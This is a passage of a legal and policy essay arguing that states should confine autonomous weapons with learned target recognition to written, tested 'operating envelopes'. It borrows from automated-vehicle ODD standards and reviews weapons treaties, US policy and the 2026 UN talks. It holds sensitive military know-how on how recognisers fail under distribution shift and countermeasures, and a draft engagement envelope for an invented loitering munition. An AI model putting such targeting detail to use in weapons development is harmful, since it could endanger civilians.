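# Operational design domains as a legal safeguard for predictable autonomous weapons

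## What an operational design domain is and what weapons law asks

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed, in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive itself. Outside those conditions, the vehicle has to hand control to a person or stop. Car makers and regulators use ODDs to put a vehicle's limits in writing. The same approach might also work for weapons that find and strike targets on their own. The argument for trying it is that the way such weapons recognise things does not match what the law expects of the people who use them.

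Newer autonomous weapons recognise targets with software that has learned from examples. This software can work very well in conditions like those it was tested in and badly in others, often with no outward sign of failure. The law of armed conflict places duties on commanders that they cannot carry out unless they can reasonably foresee what a weapon will do. If a weapon was tested only in summer, a commander who launches it in snow has no basis for predicting how it will behave.

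### The conditions a car is built for

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International, a professional association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include environmental, geographic and time-of-day limits, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

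A hypothetical driving feature is designed to work only on mapped motorways, in daylight, on a dry surface and below 80 km/h. All four conditions must hold at once, so a car doing 60 km/h on a mapped motorway at noon is outside its ODD if steady rain has made the road wet. SAE's examples include a vehicle that drives only within one military base, only by day, and never above 25 mph.

EU law already uses the concept. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses the SAE definition almost word for word. A UN forum approved the first global rules for driverless cars in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft UN regulation on approving such vehicles will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object,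 according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026).

The SAE defines an ODD by the conditions a system is designed for, which is not enough for a weapon. Engineers usually test a system in fewer conditions than they design it for, because no test programme covers every combination (five conditions with four settings each already make 1,024). The conditions it meets in use may differ from both. Suppose the test fleet for the motorway feature drove from April to September. In December, a customer's car drives on a dry, mapped motorway in daylight, with the sun low and shining straight into its camera. The car is still within its ODD, but nobody has tested the feature in those conditions.

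So the equivalent for weapons needs a stricter meaning. A weapon's operating envelope is the set of written conditions of target, place, time and surroundings under which its developers have tested it and a state has approved it. Actual conditions are those the weapon meets in use. Envelope exit is the moment when actual conditions move outside the envelope.

Guidance from the University of York on automated vehicles comes close to this stricter sense. Under this guidance, the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show enough safety within those conditions, it should restrict them further. Restricting the domain until the evidence covers it is probably the most useful practice weapons reviewers could adopt from automated vehicle guidance.

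### At the boundary

When a car leaves its ODD, its required response depends on whether it can rely on a person to take over. At Level 3 of SAE International's scale of driving automation, the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, and it must keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. At Level 4 it cannot rely on anyone, so it must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless city vehicle has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

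The European Commission made this binding for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the car must recognise its conditions, including rain and snow, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. The car must detect when a condition is no longer met and be able to anticipate leaving the ODD. When it reaches the boundary, it manoeuvres to a safe stop and warns the operator, if there is one.

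Both sets of rules allow some leeway. Under the SAE standard, a brief change in conditions does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. A car that needs visible lane lines may use its map and the vehicle ahead to get through a short faded stretch, and it requests help only if the lines stay hidden. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes a similar allowance for self-parking cars. If such a car only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once it confirms it is back inside. This is sensible for a car that may never exceed 30 km/h in a parking area, but the same leeway in a weapon could lead to a strike based on a doubtful reading.

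The rule for cars also assumes that the vehicle can reach a safe state. A stopped car is mostly harmless, but an armed munition in flight has nowhere safe to stop.

### How a recogniser learns, and where it fails

To build a learned recogniser, developers collect images and people label each one as a launcher, tractor or lorry. A program with a very large number of adjustable values guesses the label of each image, and a training procedure adjusts the values slightly after each round to improve the guesses. When the developers are satisfied, they fix the values and count the errors on images they had kept back. Nobody specifies what a launcher looks like, so the model uses whatever separates the labels in that collection, which may be the tracks and the radar mast, or the sand on which the launchers stood.

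The images held back for testing usually come from the same collection as the rest. A good score on them is therefore good evidence of how the model will perform in conditions like those in the collection, but weak evidence of how it will perform in others. Distribution shift is the difference between the data developers use to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

An invented weapon makes the effect easy to calculate. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Its targets are tracked air-defence vehicles. Suppose (the numbers are invented too) that its recogniser mistakes a tractor for a target in 0.2% of looks over summer fields and in 5% of looks over snow. The overall error rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share of the looks times the error rate in that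 condition. If 95% of the test looks were over summer fields and 5% over snow, the testers measure

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.44%.

Now the weapon goes to a winter campaign in which nine looks in ten are over snow:

0.10 × 0.2% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.52%.

The rate is ten times higher, although the weapon has not changed, because the mix of conditions in the war differed from the mix in the tests. The testers' average was correct for the conditions they tested. If the test set had contained no snow, the 5% would not have appeared in anyone's figures.

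In a second kind of shift, the image stays the same but the right answer changes. For example, an allied army may buy the same launcher that the weapon was trained to attack, or a museum may display one outdoors. The recogniser still identifies the launcher's shape as accurately as before, but the weapon should not strike it. This is one reason an envelope has to cover place and time as well as weather and light.

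All of this assumes a model that does not change after testing. Some systems could keep learning in the field, and tests done on an earlier version of such a weapon cannot define an envelope for the current one. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, judge that systems that learn in real time could almost certainly not undergo the testing that makes a weapon permissible to field.

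### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood take as the standard one, is substantially the same and expressly includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the laws of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the particular object it hits, or the exact time and place of the strike.

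In September 2026, a UN expert group working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a narrower description, with the support of 128 countries according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It covers lethal systems, meaning those that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this addition narrows the description much, because debris from a missile interceptor can also kill. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), keeps a weapon in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. On that approach, writing operating limits for an autonomous weapon does not remove it from the category.

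The definition covers weapons that date from well back in the last century. One example is the close-in gun, a rapid-firing cannon that protects a warship from missiles. In its automatic mode, a radar tracks whatever approaches, a computer compares its speed and course with set values, and the gun fires when they match. An engineer can read those values and work out that a slow aircraft on another course will not trigger a burst. The ICRC observes that militaries mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians and under a supervisor who can call off the attack.

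The example weapon has no such page. Its target profile is contained in the values that training produced, and nobody can tell by reading those values which tractors it will classify as launchers, or in what light. Testing has to provide the knowledge that, for the gun, comes from inspection.

### What the law asks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its articles matter most here.

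- **Article 36** obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the legal review.
- **Article 48** lays down the principle of distinction. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.
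- **Article 51** prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
- **Article 57** requires precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, must choose means that keep civilian harm down, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

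The word "predictable" does not appear in any of these rules, but there is a strong case for inferring the requirement. A reviewer cannot determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful without some idea of what the weapon does, and a commander cannot weigh expected harm without some idea of what harm to expect. Predictability is only a precondition for lawful use, since a weapon that attacked ambulances every time would be predictable but still unlawful.

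The ICRC goes further than the treaty text. It regards the use of a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing". It also holds that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. On this reading, commanders must judge in advance whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, across the whole area and period of activity, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, but there is a logic to its reading. If the attack began only when the weapon selected its target, the legal judgement would be due when no human was making a decision.

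Not all states have accepted this much. A United Nations transcript records that Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law. No new treaty is close, so existing law has to govern these weapons for now. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the convention's review conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations, and that states undertook only to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status.

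The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either, though Russia, China, Britain and France are. The non-parties remain bound by the 1949 Geneva Conventions, by any other weapons treaties they have joined, and by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice consistently and accept it as law. The ICRC's study of customary law lists distinction, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty of precautions among those rules. The United States has disputed the study's methods but accepts distinction as binding. Lawyers disagree, however, on whether the legal review required by Article 36 is also a customary duty. The United States has nonetheless reviewed its new weapons since 1974 under its own policy.

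The ICRC thinks that commanders can make the advance judgement only under "strict constraints" on the weapon and its surroundings, though it would still ban some autonomous weapons outright, including any that target people. It also warns that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime, a much smaller problem for designers of automated motorway driving. Still, developers can predict how a learned recogniser will perform only in conditions like those they tested, and people who use a weapon are legally expected to foresee its effects. The state should therefore borrow the approach used for road vehicles, writing down the tested conditions and confining the weapon to them.

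## Operating limits already written into weapons law and military policy

States have set written conditions on the use of automatic weapons for more than a century, starting with sea mines. A contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, with nobody watching. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose from their moorings, drifted into shipping lanes and kept sinking merchant ships after the war ended. The delegates at The Hague in 1907 had no way to make mines explode only under warships, so they limited the conditions under which a mine could stay dangerous.

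### Mines that make themselves harmless

Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII, on automatic submarine contact mines, forbids states to lay anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose. Unanchored mines must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their mark. An anchored mine already has the parts of an operating envelope, since the mooring marks the boundary, a broken chain is the exit, and the mine must detect the exit and respond to it unaided. This is easy to engineer with a spring held back by the tension of the chain.

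The convention is much less strict about mines that are still moored, though a moored mine will sink a hospital ship as readily as a cruiser. States must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, but the treaty does not specify how long. It forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping, but a navy can nearly always claim another purpose. Its wording does not cover the magnetic and acoustic mines of later wars. Strictly, it applies only when every state in the war is a party to it, though lawyers mostly treat its core rules as customary law.

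Amended Protocol II, a 1996 protocol on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, applies the same idea through numerical limits. An anti-personnel mine that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must have a mechanism that destroys it after a set period and a back-up that permanently deactivates it, typically when a battery runs flat. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

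If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain intact on day 31, but no more than 10 to still work on day 120. If 1,000 did fail to destroy themselves, the back-up would have to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. Unlike most limits in weapons law, figures like these can be checked on a test range.

The protocol also lets a state replace controls inside the weapon with controls on the area around it. An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism if it marks, fences and monitors the area to keep civilians out, and clears it before leaving. The rules are weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need such mechanisms only as far as is feasible and for which the protocol sets no failure rates. These mines are the closest in purpose to the example weapon, which also attacks vehicles.

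The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye are parties to Amended Protocol II, although several have not joined Additional Protocol I. Governments that resist new law on autonomous weapons have therefore already accepted binding, numerical design limits on a weapon that goes off without a human decision. The limits are narrow, though, and apply to a mechanism that engineers can measure.

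Neither treaty addresses how a weapon recognizes targets. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions comes closer. It does not ban a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. A weapon's legality under this convention therefore depends partly on its ability to detect a target, but the convention does not specify how well it must do so or in what weather.

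### Directive 3000.09

The most developed set of limits for autonomous weapons in general is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012, rewrote it in January 2023, and does not seem to have published a revision in 2026.

Under the 2023 text, testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence in how a weapon will behave. The weapon must function as anticipated in realistic surroundings against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. It must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints, in line with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek the operator's input before continuing. Of these constraints, the 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe.

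Of all the official texts, this clause comes closest to setting an operating envelope and a rule for what happens when the weapon leaves it. Its weak point is the reference to intentions. A commander might send the example weapon to search a square of 10 km by 10 km for 60 minutes for tracked air-defence vehicles, and give no instruction about snow. After 40 minutes, the weapon dives on a tractor in a snow-covered field. It has stayed within the time and the area, and its software has classified the tractor as a permitted target. Its developers may never have tested it over snow, but the directive does not expressly oblige anyone to turn the list of tested conditions into limits that the weapon enforces. A careful commander who had been told that snow mattered would add it to the constraints.

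The directive also requires a legal review and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior officials' approval, though not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. Officials and officers must follow the directive, but it is internal policy, so a later secretary can rewrite it without congressional approval, and it gives other states no rights.

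### The HALO Act

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would put much of the directive into statute. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Armed Services. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

| Matter | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act, as introduced |
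|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe, area, and other environmental and operational constraints | Timeframe, area, a designated set of potential targets, and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Terminate, or seek operator input before continuing | Terminate until the operator and commander have completed a further evaluation |
| Adaptive enemies | Function as anticipated despite realistic countermeasures | The same aim, tested with realistic civilian presence and by teams who try to manipulate the system |
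| Changed algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures | New approval if the difference is substantial | New review if the difference is material |
| Urgent need | Senior approval can be waived | No general waiver |

The difference in the second row would affect how the example weapon handles a doubtful vehicle. Under the directive, it could keep circling while it referred the vehicle to an operator. Under the bill, it would end the engagement, and people would then assess the deficiencies and recommend changes before anyone prepared it to engage again. For a munition with twenty minutes of fuel left, that would usually end the mission.

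The bill would also prevent a weapon from widening its own authorised targets, area, time or context without explicit human authorisation. This rule would not ensure that the original limits matched the conditions in which the weapon was tested.

The clause on lost communications is harder to interpret. The 2012 directive had a similar one, but only for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a human has already selected. The bill extends it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If the link fails, such a weapon may not select and engage individual targets, groups, classes or types "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The wording favours letting the example weapon continue when jamming cuts its link, because the operator selected the type "tracked air-defence vehicle" before launch and the clause lists types among the things an operator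 can select. On a stricter reading, the weapon must stop because no human has picked out a particular vehicle, but a committee that wanted that rule would have to redraft the clause.

Other parts of the bill also need work. Its exemption for urgent defensive systems covers weapons used only against incoming munitions, and separately lists "unmanned aircraft systems". This could be read as exempting drones themselves, though the drafters probably meant defence against drones. The example weapon would not qualify under either reading, because the exemption applies only where death or serious injury is not foreseeable, and air-defence vehicles have crews. Another section would make the department stop using any existing system that failed an initial compliance review. That is hard to reconcile with the reporting section, which calls for twice-yearly explanations of why some non-compliant systems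 remain in the field.

### From the December draft to the September elements

The United Nations expert group that agreed on a description of these weapons in September 2026 had spent three years drafting a set of rules. The December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), was the most specific about operating limits. Under this draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake alone. States should also confine its operation to "a defined perimeter", restrict it to military objects, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

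These were recommendations, worded with "should". A separate paragraph prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances of its use. Together the two parts came fairly close to the argument for an operating envelope, since a state that could not foresee what its weapon would do over snow could not lawfully use it there. But everything was provisional until the group had agreed on the whole.

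The group adopted its final set of elements on 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office's meeting page lists a draft circulated on 7 July and a revised draft on 3 September (UNODA, 2026). The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

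Some limits remained in the adopted measures, which 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists as operation under responsible human command, appropriate limits on the operation's scale, target types, duration and geographical range, and the means to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Its summary does not include the number of engagements.

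The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) noted in August that the July draft had already dropped the restriction to military objects, and the group did not restore it. After the adoption, France named other gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's changing its own mission parameters, and the technical side of testing. The United States also listed the review of modifications among the subjects that needed more time. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye was still stating its interpretation of a clause on mission parameters on the last day, before the adoption, so the group probably deleted or weakened that limit in the final hours.

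The most serious loss is a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to the ICRC, the ban had broad support but did not enter the final text. The group's chair described weaker risk-reduction measures that remain, based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A government could cite this requirement to justify an operating envelope, but it would not have to write one.

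The adopted description makes it unclear where an envelope's edges lie. It covers a "combination" of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can select and strike a target. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required functional integration, meaning that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Under the adopted description, a distant radar that merely could feed data to the munition may be part of the system, and the combination may change from one strike to the next. If testers approved the example weapon with its own camera and a field unit later cues it from an untested radar, the system may no longer be the one they approved, even if the weather and target are within the approved limits.

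The group excluded attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific target and the timing. Its chair explained on the last day that a formation those people had identified could count as a specific group of targets, but a category within which the weapon selects its own targets could not. A munition sent against one known battery at a chosen moment can therefore fall outside the description, while the example weapon stays inside it because it is instructed to find any tracked air-defence vehicle in the area.

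### The Review Conference and the dispute over a treaty

The convention's Review Conference in Geneva endorsed the elements in November 2026 but left their legal status open. Its final document gives the expert group ten meeting days a year to turn them into an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and a report is due in 2028. The group is to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Because the group works by consensus, any state can block the recommendation.

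Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to the conference 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's meetings. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. The conference adopted the ten days a year from the American plan but did not decide whether the document would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, said around 100 countries supported binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count of 98 halfway through the week. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling on the convention's parties to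 move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among the nine that abstained.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its long-standing proposal would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to places without civilians. It also calls for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The only permitted targets would be military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and may lose that status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. A weapon programmed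 to hit that bus might strike it after the soldiers had left and it had returned to ordinary service.

This limit would help the example weapon's users, because air-defence vehicles do not gain and lose military status as buses do, but it would not help the recogniser tell such a vehicle from a tractor. A treaty could adopt all the ICRC's limits on targets, time and place and still rely on its general ban on unpredictable weapons to address the winter problem. This is one reason the loss of that ban from the September text matters so much.

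Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and would leave each state to decide how humans control these weapons. It told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harmful effects of war. The United States argued in November that good use of autonomy can lower the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It also prefers a non-binding text because states can apply it at once and revise it as the technology changes. Türkiye holds that even the clauses with "must" in the September elements reflect only duties each state already has, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

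The argument about changing technology has some force. A treaty that fixed an acceptable error rate for image recognition in 2026 could be out of date by 2028, whereas a 30-day limit on a mine's life has remained suitable. But a treaty could require each state to record the conditions in which it has tested a weapon and to use the weapon only in those conditions, without specifying them itself. That duty would not go out of date as image recognition improved. It would also preserve the benefit that Russia and the United States describe, because a weapon spares civilians by recognising targets well, and its users have evidence of this only for the conditions in which it has been tested.

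A binding protocol might also fail to cover some of the largest arms producers, because it binds only the states that join it and they are among its opponents. In 2024 Japan's government argued for effective rules rather than binding ones, and for keeping states with advanced technology involved. Austria fears that without binding rules, each state will interpret existing law in its own way. Both concerns are reasonable, and because the convention works by consensus, it may well produce a text that satisfies neither government.

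### What binds a state today

The binding rules for the example weapon are the general ones on distinction, indiscriminate attacks and precautions, along with legal review for parties to Additional Protocol I. The numerical limits in Amended Protocol II do not apply because the weapon is not a mine, and the 1907 torpedo rule does not apply either. No treaty therefore sets how long the weapon may circle, over what area, or what it must do if it finds no target.

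The United States would have to apply its directive as a matter of policy. The September elements add no obligation of their own, as Panama and Türkiye both stressed from opposite sides of the argument. Nothing in the treaties, the directive, the bill or the elements requires an operational design domain by that name or obliges a state to limit a weapon with learned recognition to the conditions in which its developers tested it.

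The legal case for such a limit must rely on inference from the general rules, and it is strongest for parties to Additional Protocol I. A state that accepts the inference can adopt the limit on its own, without waiting for the expert group's 2028 report.

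## Writing the operating envelope: targets, place, time, civilians and countermeasures

A state that confines a weapon to its tested conditions has to specify those conditions in words and numbers. Makers of automated cars have the same task, and standards bodies have published templates for it. The templates cover weather and light well and nearby people in less detail, but they leave out the enemy. Whoever writes a weapon's operating envelope can use the same method but will have to supply much of the content.

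### Templates from cars and aircraft

The main template for cars is ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023). It sorts a vehicle's operating conditions into fixed scenery, such as junctions and tunnels; environmental conditions, such as rain, light and radio links; and moving things, including traffic and the vehicle itself. It then divides each category into finer attributes, and the writer marks which ones the ODD includes, excludes or allows only under a condition.

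ISO distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions where the vehicle is meant to be used, and the "current operational domain", the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. For a weapon, these would be the conditions in the theatre of war and those around the weapon at a given moment. Comparing the envelope with the theatre before shipping the weapon is an easy way to find gaps. There will always be some gaps, because in ISO's view no practical ODD covers everything a vehicle may meet. ISO therefore calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

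An earlier British document, Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), was more specific about units. It required anyone who set a rain limit to give it in millimetres per hour and to state the period and area over which they measured it. The period can change the category, since a storm that drops 6 mm in ten minutes and then stops is moderate rain when averaged over an hour (6 mm/h) but heavy rain when averaged over the ten minutes (36 mm/h). The taxonomy also required anyone who chose a general category to comply with everything beneath it, even if the ODD did not mention the details. The British Standards Institution (BSI) explains in *Operational design domain* (2025) that this work informed the ISO standard and that BSI has since rewritten it as a guide to applying that standard.

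The 2020 document also shows how easy it is to make mistakes when writing limits. In one of its sample ODDs, for a trial in a London park, the checklist allows snow and standing water at "small depths only", but the prose version allows both without mentioning depth. Another sample permits bends with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which literally means a radius under two millimetres. The intended limit was almost certainly a radius of at least 500 m. Such mistakes do little harm in a guide for park shuttles, but in a weapon's envelope they could determine whether a strike was within the approval.

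The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the ODD concept to the learned component as well as to the whole machine. According to Stefani (2026), its guidelines require an applicant to show that the ODD is complete. This is compatible with ISO's view that no ODD covers everything if "complete" means that the applicant has left no gaps inside the conditions it declares. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation.

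Aviation engineers have paid particular attention to the data a model receives. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) build the ODD of a learned aircraft component around its data, whereas car makers build theirs around driving scenarios. Translating assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the learned part is hard, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do it.

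The example weapon has the same problem. Suppose its camera spreads 1,000 pixels across a 20-degree view, and its developers trained the recogniser only on images in which the vehicle was at least 20 pixels long. At 1 km the view is about 353 m wide, so each pixel covers about 0.35 m and a seven-metre vehicle fills about 20 pixels. At 2 km it fills only ten. The recogniser's 20-pixel limit therefore becomes a 1 km range limit for the weapon, which is the only form of the limit a commander can use.

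### Defence checklists

Defence researchers have produced lists that could help someone write an operating envelope, although most cover far more than operating conditions. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for the US Navy, groups 565 questions about risk, gathered from hundreds of documents, under 13 headings, including the presence of protected people and objects, the adequacy of testing, and a mission's duration and geographic extent. A procurement office can turn each question into a "shall" statement in a contract, and a commander can use it as a check before a mission. The full list would probably be more useful to the procurement office than to a commander with an hour to plan.

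*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that developers keep a record of each autonomous function's intended uses, known risks, internal parts, external dependencies such as networks, and possible interactions with the weapon's other functions. These records are a sensible starting point for an envelope. If the example weapon's recogniser works in haze but its developers have tested its navigation only in clear air, the weapon as a whole has been tested only in clear air.

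Writers can test a draft against hypothetical missions to find what it has missed. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, catalogues such missions for lethal autonomous weapon systems on land, at sea and in the air. It is intended partly for national legal reviews and leaves the legal conclusions to its users.

### What to limit, and who can check

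*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, has the most useful grouping of limits for weapons. It separates limits on the weapon, on its environment and on its interaction with people. A state can limit the weapon's targets, area, duration and effects, and build in fail-safes. It can control the environment by keeping civilians out, for example with barriers or an exclusion zone at sea. It can also require people to supervise the weapon and give them the power to intervene or switch it off.

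These controls partly compensate for one another. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon itself are more necessary if an enemy may jam the link to the operator. A writer can use this grouping to decide what to limit, but still has to work out who can check each limit during a mission. The values fall into three classes.

- **Measured by the weapon.** Elapsed time is the simplest case. The limit can be a threshold that the weapon applies in flight.
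- **Known only to headquarters.** The camera cannot show whether an allied brigade has moved the same type of launcher into the area. The limit becomes a condition of launch, and the information behind it ages during the search.
- **Known to nobody in time.** A family may have taken shelter in a barn beside the launcher ten minutes ago. The envelope can forbid a strike near them, but nobody will be able to apply the rule.

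An envelope should limit how old headquarters' information can be at the last possible strike, rather than at the start of the search, because harm occurs at the strike. If an aerial photograph is 90 minutes old when the weapon starts a 40-minute search, it will be 130 minutes old at the last possible strike.

When nobody can know a value in time, the writer has to limit something else. For example, if nobody can tell who is inside a barn, the envelope can exclude farmyards. This rules out some lawful targets, which is a reason to expect armies to resist it.

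### The example weapon's draft envelope

The values in the draft below are all invented. The last five rows are test parameters with three levels each, so testers have 243 combinations to consider. A level stays in the envelope only if the tests support it.

| Parameter | Limit or levels in the draft | Who can know the value |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Three named types of tracked air-defence vehicle | Weapon estimates the type; headquarters knows which forces own such vehicles |
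| Area | 10 km by 10 km | Weapon |
| Duration | 40 minutes from activation | Weapon |
| Strikes | One per weapon; at most four weapons in the same area | Weapon for its own strike; headquarters for the total |
| Navigation | Position error below 250 m | Weapon, unless the enemy sends false signals |
| Link | Delay below 5 seconds when the operator relies on it | Weapon and operator |
| Civilians | None known in the area, from information at most two hours old at the last possible strike | Headquarters in part; nobody in full |
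| Terrain | 1: open fields; 2: fields and woodland; 3: villages | Headquarters and weapon, from maps |
| Visibility | 1: over 5 km; 2: 2 to 5 km; 3: 1 to 2 km | Weapon roughly; headquarters from forecasts |
| Season | 1: green vegetation; 2: bare ground; 3: snow cover | Headquarters, from recent images |
| Target exposure | 1: in full view; 2: up to half hidden; 3: more than half hidden | The enemy; nobody on the attacking side before the search |
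| Countermeasure level | 1: none; 2: tested nets or smoke; 3: tested decoys or satellite jamming as well | Headquarters for familiar devices; nobody for new ones |

An order to search for an hour, as in the earlier example about the American directive, would fall outside this envelope. Using a photograph that was already 90 minutes old at launch would too, because the photograph would be more than two hours old before the search ended.

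A table like this is easy to fill in, but as Khastgir points out for cars, it captures dependencies between conditions badly. If camouflage nets confuse the recogniser only over bare ground, the table is wrong even though its rows for season and countermeasures are each correct. The envelope therefore needs written exceptions below the table.

### Area, duration and number of strikes

The area is a set of coordinates, the duration is a number of minutes, and the weapon can measure both. The two limits interact because a longer search gives people and vehicles from farther away time to enter the area.

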